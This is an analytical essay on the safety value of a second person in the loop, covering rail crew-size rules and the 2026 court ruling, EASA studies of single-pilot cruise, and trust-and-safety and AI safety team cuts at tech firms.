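PTC also covers only about 42 per cent of the American network, and it breaks down. BNSF, Amtrak and Norfolk Southern all had unplanned outages in 2023. PTC can add to the engineer's work too. FRA staff have seen engineers run past the track they had permission to use while busy responding to it.

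### Lac-Mégantic

On 5 July 2013 an engineer drove a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil to Nantes, Quebec, for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the engineer worked alone under the railway's special instructions for one-person trains. The railway sometimes ran this train with a conductor and sometimes without. The engineer had made about 60 trips on it in the previous year, about 20 of them alone.

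At around 10.50 p.m. the engineer parked the train on a slope about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic and set hand brakes on the five locomotives, a caboose and a boxcar, but on none of the tank cars. The engineer tested the hand brakes by releasing the train's automatic brakes but left the locomotives' separate air brakes on, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

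The lead locomotive was smoking badly, and the engineer and a controller in Maine agreed to leave the problem until morning. The closest thing to a second opinion at the scene came from a taxi driver, who noticed oil landing on the windscreen and questioned whether to leave the locomotive in that state. The engineer replied that the railway knew about it, then went to a hotel.

At 11.40 p.m. somebody reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by shutting down the locomotive. The railway could not reach an employee with experience of driving and repairing locomotives, so it sent a track foreman. The controller at Farnham, more than 100 miles away, was a qualified engineer who had parked trains at Nantes, and discussed the train's condition with the foreman and the firefighters. But with no locomotive running, air slowly leaked out of the brakes. At about 1 a.m. the train began to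 roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the oil caught fire and exploded, killing 47 people.

A conductor could best have prevented it in the 40 minutes before the taxi came, by setting hand brakes on some of the tank cars or pointing out the flaw in the test. But a conductor who depended heavily on the engineer, as Swain and Guttmann assume for this kind of checking, would have missed the mistake at least half the time. By the time of the fire, both would probably have been at the hotel.

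The Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the accident, but they also did not find that it made no difference. People on both sides who cite the disaster tend to overlook this distinction.

### The same missing data, used both ways

A month after the disaster, the FRA asked an advisory committee to study crew sizes, but its working group couldn't agree on a recommendation. In 2016 the agency proposed a minimum of two people per train, with exceptions. It admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe.

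It relied partly on Lac-Mégantic and partly on a collision at Casselton, North Dakota, where a train carrying crude oil hit a derailed grain train. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three. The extra people did not prevent the collision, but crew members helped keep the oil fire from spreading. The FRA argued in 2016 that one person could not have done as much.

In 2019, under a new administration, the FRA withdrew the proposal. It now thought that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the same response at Casselton. It attributed Lac-Mégantic to an employee's failure to follow rules rather than to the lack of a colleague. That argument is weak, because catching such failures is a large part of a second person's job. The FRA relied mainly on a better argument, that its accident data did not establish that one-person trains were less safe.

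The FRA also tried to stop states from requiring larger crews. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the withdrawal. It ruled that a lack of data could not justify what amounted to nationwide permission for one-person trains.

So the FRA used the same gap in the data to support a proposal and then to drop it. The burden of proof had changed in between. Unions lose for lack of data if they have to show that one-person trains are more dangerous, and railroads may lose for the same reason if they have to show that these trains are equally safe.

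Part of the problem was that the FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train, but not how many were in the cab controlling it. In 2016 the NTSB recommended adding this number to the form and using the data to evaluate crew-size rules.

Better forms would not have solved the problem quickly, though. Human error caused about 1.34 train accidents per million train miles in 2022. If the rate with one-person crews were twice as high, researchers would need about 8 million miles of one-person running to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even if they knew the two-person rate exactly. If the rate were only 10 per cent higher, they would need about 600 million miles. They would also have to allow for the shorter, slower trains that smaller railroads tend to use, since those railroads run most of the one-person trains. No realistic amount of running would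 be enough to detect a difference in the rate of disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic.

### The 2024 rule

The FRA proposed a new rule in 2022 and issued the final version in April 2024. The rule requires two crew members per train by default. The requirements for a freight railroad to run a train with one person depend on its size, its cargo and whether it was already running one-person trains.

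| Freight railroad | What it must do to run a train with one person |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, already doing so for at least two years | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter |
| Small or regional, starting now, without the most hazardous cargoes | The same, before it starts |
| Small or regional, starting now, with those cargoes | Get FRA approval, based on a risk assessment |
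| One of the largest railroads, with any cargo | Get FRA approval, based on a risk assessment |

An alerter sounds alarms if the engineer does nothing for a while, and stops the train if there is still no response. At low speeds the warning comes after about two minutes, during which a train going 20 mph travels two-thirds of a mile. The device protects against an engineer's collapse, but not against mistakes by an engineer who is awake. Accidents caused by an engineer's collapse are also the only type that the FRA specifically predicts the rule could make less likely, and that reduction would come from the alerter rather than the second person.

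To get approval, a railroad must show that its one-person operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. Europe's aviation regulator applies a similar test of equivalent safety to flying with one pilot. The FRA first proposed requiring only that an operation be "consistent with railroad safety", but changed this to give railroads a clearer baseline. A railroad therefore cannot win approval by arguing that one person is safe enough. It has to match the safety of two people, even if that is more than the public would reasonably demand. The FRA takes public comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120.

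Smaller railroads face a much lighter burden of proof. One that has hauled hazardous cargo with a one-person crew for two years can continue without a risk assessment, although the train at Lac-Mégantic also had hazardous cargo and a crew of one. The FRA defends this exemption by citing the new safety requirements and the two years of accident records. By the arithmetic above, two years on a small railroad is far too short to show much about rare accidents.

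### The railroads' evidence

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the largest freight railroads, commissioned several studies from the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The studies describe one-person trains in Europe and elsewhere and attribute low accident rates to investment in track and technology, not to crew size. The railroads also point to the Indiana Rail Road, which has used one-person crews since 1997.

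The Federal Railroad Administration replied that these operations are too different from those of the largest American railroads. European freight trains average about 40 cars, while some American ones are nearly three miles long. European dispatchers can set switches remotely, so a lone driver has less reason to leave the cab. European Union rules also require a device like an alerter on one-person trains, and Germany requires a second person if the device fails. The Indiana Rail Road told the agency that its one-person trains carried a single, nonhazardous commodity.

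These are fair objections, but the railroads' evidence does show that one person can run a freight train safely on a suitable line with suitable equipment, so a second person can't be essential everywhere. It is a poor guide to what would happen with one person running a three-mile train carrying chlorine.

To handle problems on long trains, Union Pacific would send a worker on the ground, called an expeditor, to trains that need help. This makes sense for mechanical faults, because walking the length of a three-mile train takes about an hour, and a worker in a pickup may reach the fault sooner if there is a road. Expeditors might also be less tired, since they would start each day from home instead of riding for hours. But the FRA noted that Union Pacific offered no comparable relief to the engineer, who would be alone in the cab with nobody to notice signs of fatigue.

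The AAR also argued that higher labour costs would push freight onto trucks, which have a worse safety record than trains. If enough freight moved, the safety rule could cause some deaths. However, the AAR's research assumed a two-person rule with no exceptions and relied on future savings from automated trucks. The FRA did not expect the rule to shift much freight.

### The crews' evidence

The FRA received about 13,500 comments on its 2022 proposal, and more than 98.5 per cent supported it. Many came from railroad workers and their unions. A former engineer described seeing a small child on the track who did not respond to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away, which the engineer said saved the child's life. Others described conductors helping to clear crossings blocked by a stopped train, including one where an ambulance was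 waiting. A firefighters' union worried that a lone engineer might be unable to tell emergency crews what the train was carrying or help separate the cars.

Accident statistics leave out such rescues, which involve physical help more than checking, and PTC can't provide that help. But the stories can't show how often a conductor makes the difference, because people with a rescue to describe or a job at stake are more likely to write in. Conductors also make mistakes. Union Pacific revoked the certificates of about 252 of them in 2021 and 2022 for breaking operating rules. The FRA reasonably cites that figure as evidence of how much responsibility conductors carry, but it is also evidence that they sometimes fail as a backup.

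### What the court decided

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The judges asked whether the FRA had acted within its powers, considered the relevant issues and explained itself reasonably. They did not have to decide whether two people are safer than one. The railroads therefore also faced a burden of proof in court, where they had to show that the agency had been unreasonable.

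Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, found at least four reasonable grounds for the rule. One was caution about a major change when trains were getting longer and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by 41 per cent between 2013 and 2022. Some safety tasks, such as securing a train with a hand brake, also need a second person to be done effectively. The FRA had also relied on six research reports about the mental demands on crews and how they work together. PTC was still new and prone to failure. Finally, the public comments supported the concerns the FRA had drawn from the research.

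The majority added that the railroads had produced no evidence that a second person makes trains less safe or that crew size has no effect. It also said the FRA did not have to wait for statistical proof, which would mean waiting for enough one-person trains to crash. It cited an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, that an agency need not wait for a disaster before acting to prevent one.

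### Judge Branch's dissent

In 2019 the FRA found that six research reports did not show one-person crews to be less safe. In 2024 it relied on the same reports to justify the rule, saying that it had previously given too little weight to their safety concerns. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected that the agency never explained why the same research now supported a different conclusion.

The FRA cited changes since 2019, but Branch found that some were not new. The FRA's evidence that trains were getting longer came from a study published in the month of the withdrawal, with data that ended in 2017. Its evidence of uncertainty about new technology came from a 2009 report, one of the six it had already considered. The rise in human error was more recent, but the FRA had not linked it to crew size. In the rule, the FRA also identified no accident caused by having one person instead of two.

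The dissent could have made its point about human error more strongly. Both sides agreed that the largest railroads ran all their main-line trains with at least two people. Much of the rise must therefore have happened with a second person on board, so it isn't evidence that removing one would make things worse. At most, it is a reason to avoid a risky change while safety is already declining.

The majority answered that there was no existing policy to reverse, because the Ninth Circuit had struck down the 2019 withdrawal. It added that even if there had been one, an agency may reconsider its reading of the evidence after a court has found its reasoning faulty. Branch replied that the FRA itself had described the rule as a change of position, and that the Ninth Circuit had never said the evidence supported a two-person rule.

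Branch has the stronger argument on the facts, because the FRA knew little more about one-person trains in 2024 than it had in 2019. But that doesn't settle whether the rule was reasonable. An agency that doesn't know whether a change is dangerous still has to decide who bears the risk in the meantime. The 2019 policy would have left that risk with railroad workers and people who live near the tracks, while the 2024 rule makes the railroads pay for a conductor who may turn out to be unnecessary.

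### The cost the FRA left out

Branch also objected to that cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, paperwork and risk assessments. The estimate left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have cut. The agency reasoned that railroads already running two-person trains would have no new expense, and that any railroad could avoid the cost by proving that one person was as safe as two.

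The omitted wages could be very large. If the rule preserved just 1,000 jobs at the $120,000 a year assumed for the invented chemical plant, it would cost $120 million a year, more than 100 times the FRA's annual figure. Nobody in the case produced a reliable estimate of the real number. The railroads reused their estimates from 2016, when the proposal was stricter. The FRA's own 2016 estimate was as high as $27.7 million over ten years, and the railroads attributed most of the drop since then to the missing wages. The majority calculated that wages explained less than a tenth of the drop.

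The FRA's reasoning works only if a railroad that could run safely with one person could also prove it. The AAR called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the majority dismissed this as speculation. But the FRA told the judges that it expected two people to remain the general rule. Since it expected most trains to keep a conductor, it should have counted at least some of the conductors' pay as a cost. This might not have changed the decision, but it would have shown how much safety the second person has to provide to be worth the money.

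A large railroad that wants to run one-person trains now needs evidence that is hard to collect without running them. The rule makes this slightly easier by allowing risk assessments to rely on judgement as well as numbers. Smaller railroads will keep producing accident records from their one-person trains, and a large railroad could try to produce the missing data in other ways, such as a limited trial. The FRA has said it could reconsider the rule if new data supported a different approach.

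After the ruling, the AAR and the association for smaller railroads said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The headline is wrong, as the court rejected the challenge. By early December there was no sign that either association had asked the court to rehear the case.

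## Airliners: what the second pilot does and whether one could do it

Modern airliners have no flight engineer, so the next person removed from the cockpit would be one of the two pilots. After the engineer left, the two pilots could still check each other's work, but a pilot alone at the controls would have nobody in the cockpit to do that.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two versions of flying with one pilot at the controls. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) would let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, with both at the controls for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operation, a more distant prospect, would remove the second pilot for the whole flight. Each would need a rule change, because EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than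 nine passenger seats.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods while the other pilot goes to the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under eMCO, a pilot could be alone for two and a half hours at a time, several times in one flight.

### Where the savings would come from

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Suppose a flight includes ten hours of cruise and has three pilots, two of whom are always at the controls. Each pilot works for 6 hours 40 minutes of the cruise and has 3 hours 20 minutes off. With eMCO, two pilots could split the ten hours, and each would have five hours off. The airline would save a third of the pilots' pay on that flight, but only one pilot at a time would be at the controls throughout the cruise.

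The saving depends on a second rule change. Safety rules limit how long a crew may be on duty, and two pilots could fly a route that now needs three only if regulators extended that limit for crews who sleep during eMCO. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, found no sign that regulators planned this. Without the change, they expect eMCO to bring airlines extra costs for automation and training, and no economic benefit.

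The duty limit also matters for safety. If it stays the same, the pilots get extra sleep on flights that two pilots could have made anyway. If it rises, the flight depends on that sleep, and waking a colleague early could force the crew to divert because they can no longer legally reach the destination.

### How the researchers compared one pilot with two

EASA commissioned a research project on both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre with the German Aerospace Centre, and published the final reports in June 2025. The project examined whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

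Zon and Roelen first described how two pilots handle a flight today. They then went through 25 situations, including a routine handover, a fuel leak and a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, a survey of pilots, industry interviews and two simulator experiments.

In many of the situations, the researchers could not judge how well the systems planned for future cockpits would work. Manufacturers said these systems would brief a returning pilot or detect a sick one, but did not provide the details.

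### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in which nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. One pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone while the captain waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar. When the pilot called for help, the captain returned within a few minutes but was supposed to only watch and catch up until 15 minutes after the call, as if recovering from sleep.

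In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal, seemed to improve and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five did so only after the heart attack. Three of those five chose an airport before the captain returned, and one of them chose Lisbon, which strong crosswinds had closed. The two pilots noticed the mistake when they went through the decision together, and diverted to Faro.

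The captain in that crew had also asked air traffic control for a course to Lisbon before they noticed the problem, so this example of a second pilot catching an error is less clear than it looks. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to pick Lisbon, having overlooked a notice about the airport, so captains could evidently make the same mistake. A structured discussion of the options helped the first crew, and a pilot can't easily have one alone.

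The second scenario was a failure of two hydraulic systems between Scotland and Iceland. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' median rating of their mental workload was 7.9 while they were in charge alone, compared with 3.0 for the medical emergency. Two pilots rated it 10 and two rated it 0. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure, and noticed only because doing so set off another warning.

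On eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying alone made the first decision about where to divert, and the crew later changed four of those decisions. Several airports were reasonable choices, so the four original decisions weren't necessarily mistakes. The experiment had no comparison flights with both pilots at the controls throughout, so it can't show how often an ordinary crew would have changed its mind.

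The clearest finding is that captains broke the 15-minute waiting rule in five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones, by working on the aircraft's computers or joining in decisions. A captain is responsible for the flight and is unlikely to sit quietly through an emergency. These captains had not really been asleep, so their help was probably useful, but a captain just woken from deep sleep might be equally keen to help and much less able to.

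Pilots were also reluctant to wake a colleague without a good reason, especially when a first officer had to wake the captain. Several said they would have waited longer on a real flight. Niedermeier and Buch recommend clear rules about when to call, since pilots who called early in the medical scenario tended to have an easier time. In the hydraulic scenario the rule was to call at the first warning, and all nine pilots called within four minutes.

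### Waking up to an engine fire

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. According to Zon and Roelen, research has found effects lasting up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested how much sleep inertia matters in an emergency.

The researchers planned to test ten crews twice each, but recruited only five and tested each once. The pilots arrived at the simulator at three in the morning, after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. The captain flew alone from 6.30 while the first officer slept in the cockpit, with electrodes recording brain activity. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the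 captain flew alone for the full two and a half hours, and the engine fire started 40 minutes after that period ended.

| Average time from the fire warning until | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer long awake (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pressed the fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Crew released the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Crew released the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
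| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But one of the three newly woken first officers did not feel fit to help, so the captain did both jobs and cross-checked the work alone. Average times don't show this kind of failure. The crew put out the fire in good time, but without the independent check that is supposed to stop a pilot from shutting down the wrong engine.

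Five crews were too few for statistical tests. The fire was also easier to handle than some real emergencies, because the first officer was already awake and in the cockpit when it started. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be much harder. At 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.

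The pilot who stayed awake may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The early start and short night must explain some of this, and the captains could not have the coffee or snacks they would normally use to stay alert. They also kept still and made fewer calls to avoid waking their colleague. So a sleeping first officer cannot watch the captain and may also make it harder for the captain to stay awake.

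### When the pilot at the controls cannot fly

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. If airlines flew ten million hours a year with one pilot at the controls and the other asleep, that rate would mean up to four or five incapacitations a year. If an automatic monitor missed one in ten, a plane would fly on with nobody fit at the controls about once every two years. This need not end in a crash if the plane is on autopilot in calm cruise and something other than the sick pilot wakes the sleeping one.

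*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident records from the 1980s. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar operations had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. This is strong evidence against single-pilot airliners without some automatic way to land, but weaker evidence against eMCO, which keeps a second pilot on board, though asleep.

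Subtler problems are far more common. Roelen and colleagues surveyed European pilots and received 6,300 usable replies. Of the 4,161 pilots who described a type of incapacitation or impairment they had come across, 39 per cent mentioned fatigue, and many of them had fallen asleep in flight or seen a colleague do so. On average, pilots reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That is thousands of times the medical rate, though pilots were answering from memory, the survey didn't define subtle incapacitation, and a few very high answers pull up the average. The reports also mean that today's two-pilot crews don't always have two alert pilots.

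A second pilot notices closed eyes, pale skin or a strange reply, and can ask what is wrong. In a 1971 simulator study, noticing that a pilot was incapacitated took between 30 seconds and four minutes, with an average of a minute and a half. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers have trouble with sunglasses and changing light. A Boeing system raises an alert if the pilots touch no switches for a set time, but in cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch any for long periods. European privacy law may restrict medical monitoring, and pilots may refuse it. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

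Even going to the toilet is difficult for a pilot flying alone. In *Report on solutions in relation to breaks due to physiological needs*, van Drongelen, Karwal and Simons (2024) found that healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, less than the two and a half hours they would spend alone. One manufacturer suggested a toilet in the cockpit area, though a pilot using it could not see the instruments or talk to air traffic control. Another wanted the pilot to wake their colleague and wait until the colleague's grogginess had passed. The procedure would treat a pilot who couldn't wait as incapacitated.

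### Unproven or unsafe?

The researchers concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. EASA accepted this, stating that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with today's cockpits. Its main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physical needs.

The research did not measure an accident rate for either kind of crew. A lone pilot chose a closed airport in one of nine simulated flights, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 48 per cent. Comparing accident rates in real flying would take a long time. If two-pilot crews had one fatal accident in every ten million hours of cruise, airlines would need about 30 million hours of eMCO without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new rate was no higher.

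A proposal can fail this test and still be very safe, as with the American rail standard of "as safe or safer". If eMCO raised an extremely small risk by a tenth, it would not be equivalent, but most passengers would probably never think about the difference.

A sleeping pilot cannot cross-check anything, and Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that fully replaces the check. The monitors they looked at are slower and less accurate than a colleague. Unless the extra sleep makes up for these losses, eMCO in today's cockpits would probably be less safe than two pilots at the controls. Nobody knows by how much, partly because the value of a cross-check depends on how independently the second pilot thinks, as the dependence formulas show. The research gives much less reason to doubt the safety of a future cockpit, because the manufacturers never let the researchers evaluate one.

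### The manufacturers, the airlines and the unions

The manufacturers argue that cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that automation can already do much of the work. Some Airbus aircraft can automatically descend if the cabin loses pressure and follow an instruction to avoid another plane. The simulator studies partly support this argument. Pilots flying alone found the workload comfortable when nothing went wrong, and several said even the double hydraulic failure was manageable in an A350, though it would have been much harder in an older or less automated aircraft.

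Supporters also point to a shortage of pilots. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a project called RESPONSE that presents reduced crews as a way to cope with growing air traffic and demand for pilots. Supporters also argue that tired pilots already doze off unintentionally, and that a proper sleep might be safer. Zon and Roelen could not establish whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested overall.

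Manufacturers would gain from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, and airlines would gain from employing fewer. This is a reason to want the technical details that manufacturers withheld from the researchers, although it doesn't make the companies' arguments wrong.

The unions mainly argue that a machine has to work as well as a colleague before it replaces one. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), published by ALPA, the main American pilots' union, calls for a new way to assess the risk of incapacitation before airlines use eMCO on large aircraft. The article closely follows a journal paper by Simons and colleagues (2025), who warn that a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness might be unable to wake the other. Simons also worked on the European project, so the article, the paper and the project are not three independent assessments. According to the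 aviation magazine FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considered the idea stalled for the time being after EASA published the project's results.

Unions, which have members' jobs to protect, helped distribute the survey on incapacitation. As with the rail workers' comments, people with a job at stake may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that these problems happen than of how often they do.

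EASA was also nervous about the subject. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the agency asked the researchers in 2023 to stop updating and promoting their website, and decided they should not present the work at public events. The researchers did hold workshops with manufacturers, airlines and unions, and EASA published their reports.

### What EASA wants from a "smart cockpit"

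EASA describes smaller crews only as a longer-term possibility. It first wants a "smart cockpit" that reduces the pilots' workload, monitors their performance and alertness, detects incapacitation and deals with security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove the benefits on normal two-pilot flights before EASA considered any new way of operating. The 2025 edition of the European Plan for Aviation Safety follows this approach.

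This order is sensible because an airline that fits a drowsiness monitor while both pilots are at the controls can compare its alerts with what the other pilot notices, and a missed case is much less likely to endanger the flight. The technology might also make two-pilot flights safer, whether or not eMCO goes ahead. But flights with two pilots at the controls can't show how alert a pilot is after two hours alone in a dark cockpit, or how readily a first officer will wake a sleeping captain. Answering those questions will take larger and more realistic simulator studies, with crews who really sleep and a comparison group that keeps both pilots at the controls.

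Full single-pilot operation is further off. EASA has certified a few small jets, including the Pilatus PC-24, for one pilot, but its rules for commercial flights still require two in any jet. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aircraft, so an accident could kill far more people. There would also be almost no time to detect that a pilot had collapsed during take-off or landing, and no second pilot on board to wake.

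## Safety staff cuts at online platforms and AI developers

Online platforms and AI developers can usually cut or rearrange their safety staff first and explain afterwards, whereas an airline can't leave one pilot alone at the controls for hours unless regulators change the rules. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022, and the company soon lost much of its safety staff. It gave specific figures only after an Australian regulator demanded them.

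### Twitter after the takeover

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent the company a legal notice asking what it was doing about online hate. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, which the Commissioner published in January 2024, gives the company's answers. The industry calls the work of keeping abuse, fraud and illegal material off a platform "trust and safety".

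| Staff worldwide | Change after October 2022 |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly by the company | −52% |
| Public policy staff | −78% |

The median time Twitter took to respond to user reports rose by 20 per cent for tweets and 75 per cent for direct messages. Moderators often back up software that scans posts, but Twitter relied entirely on users to report hateful direct messages, so the moderators who handled those reports were not a backup.

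A 20 per cent delay seems small for a company that had lost half its moderators. Contractors may have taken on some of the work, since the staffing figure covers only direct employees. The company may also have had spare capacity. If a platform receives 4,000 reports a day and its moderators can handle 10,000, half the team can still handle 5,000, and users notice little on a normal day. But if a riot or an election raises the number to 6,000 a day for a week, the smaller team ends the week with 7,000 unanswered reports and needs another week to clear them. A median over several months would hardly show this backlog.

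The regulator said that the cuts "coincided" with slower responses, but did not say that they caused them. Over roughly the same period, Twitter reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct, and gave them no extra scrutiny. If some of those users broke the rules again, the additional reports would have slowed even a full team. The figures may also contain errors, because several of the company's first answers were wrong or incomplete, and the regulator formally found that the company had failed to comply with the notice.

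Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent higher from Musk's purchase until at least May 2023 than in the months before. But the rise began shortly before he took over, so the cuts can't have started it, and the researchers say they can't attribute it to any particular policy. Having fewer moderators probably slowed responses. It is much less clear whether it also increased hate speech, because the company's owner, rules and user base all changed at about the same time.

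The cuts continued after the period the Australian notice covered. In May 2024 the European Commission said X's latest transparency report under EU law showed almost 20 per cent fewer moderators than its October 2023 report. The number of EU languages they covered had fallen from 11 to 7. A user who reports a threat in one of the four dropped languages may now depend on translation software.

### Software that decides what humans review

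NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, which check whether a new feature could harm users or violate their privacy. Human assessors previously had to approve changes. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for new and complex ones, but internal documents seen by NPR showed it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

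Automating reviews and cutting reviewers are separate decisions, and automation could improve safety if the reviewers stay. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a month, of which 50 carry a serious risk. Reviewers who have to look at all 1,000 are rushed and miss 20 per cent of the risky ones, so 10 get through. If software approves the 900 changes that look safest, but wrongly includes 5 risky ones, the same reviewers have ten times as long for each of the remaining 100. They miss only 5 per cent of the 45 risky changes among them, so about 7 get through in total instead of 10.

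If the company then dismisses nine in ten reviewers, those who remain are as rushed as they were at the start. They miss 9 of the 45 risky changes, and the software let through another 5, for a total of 14. The new system is now worse than the old one, even though the software has not changed.

The software also relies on information from the team that wants to launch the feature. A team that hasn't noticed a danger won't mention it in the questionnaire, so the review may depend heavily on the team's judgement. A human reviewer also relies on what the team reports, but can ask questions that aren't on the form.

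In August 2025 TikTok put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk. It planned to move work to other European offices and outside contractors, and to use AI for more of the moderation. The company said that automated systems already removed 85 per cent of the content it took down for breaking its rules.

The share of removals made by software is a poor guide to whether moderators are still needed. If software removes 85 posts and moderators remove 15, the software's share is 85 per cent. If the company then cuts moderators and they remove only 7, the share rises to 92 per cent, even though the software has not improved and 8 more harmful posts stay up. A better test would be to have experts count how many posts break the rules in a random sample of those still online. Automated moderation does have the advantage that fewer people spend their working day watching violent videos.

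### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Changes at AI developers are harder to measure. OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that study the dangers of its models. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, covers the changes up to April 2025. The newsletter Platformer reported the end of the Mission Alignment team, and several news outlets covered the changes in the summer of 2026.

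| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| July 2024 | Preparedness | OpenAI moved the head to research on AI reasoning |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | The head resigned and other departments absorbed the team |
| Spring 2025 | Preparedness | The next head moved to a healthcare project |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its members other jobs |
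| July 2026 | All safety teams | The head of safety left and OpenAI merged safety with research |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness | Another head moved on, and accounts differ on whether the team survived |

Superalignment worked on how to safely build AI smarter than humans. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Mission Alignment was a small team that promoted the company's stated mission of making such AI benefit everyone. Preparedness assesses whether models could contribute to catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

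None of these accounts documents a layoff of safety staff at OpenAI. X cut people, which reduced the hours available for checking, while OpenAI mostly moved its safety staff to other teams, which can leave the hours unchanged but alters who sets priorities and who hears about problems. Some of the changes in the table only replaced a leader. A company can have good reasons for doing that, but a new head needs time to learn the job and to be taken seriously. The Preparedness team has had at least three heads since OpenAI set it up in 2023.

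A company can also deny a safety team resources before disbanding it. Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power the company had promised it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had a grievance, but a broken promise about computing power is a more specific complaint than most departing employees make. Investigators found a similar problem at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when they concluded that its safety organisation lacked resources.

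No AI developer appears to publish safety headcounts that outsiders could compare from year to year. OpenAI has disbanded safety teams, but it has also grown a great deal and may well have more people working on safety now than in 2024. xAI, Musk's AI company, is difficult to judge for the same lack of figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade for safety, along with China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, but the grade doesn't show whether a company has cut its safety staff or never had many.

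### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. According to the report, OpenAI described the changes as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The Next Web repeated the account in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later said it should have asked.

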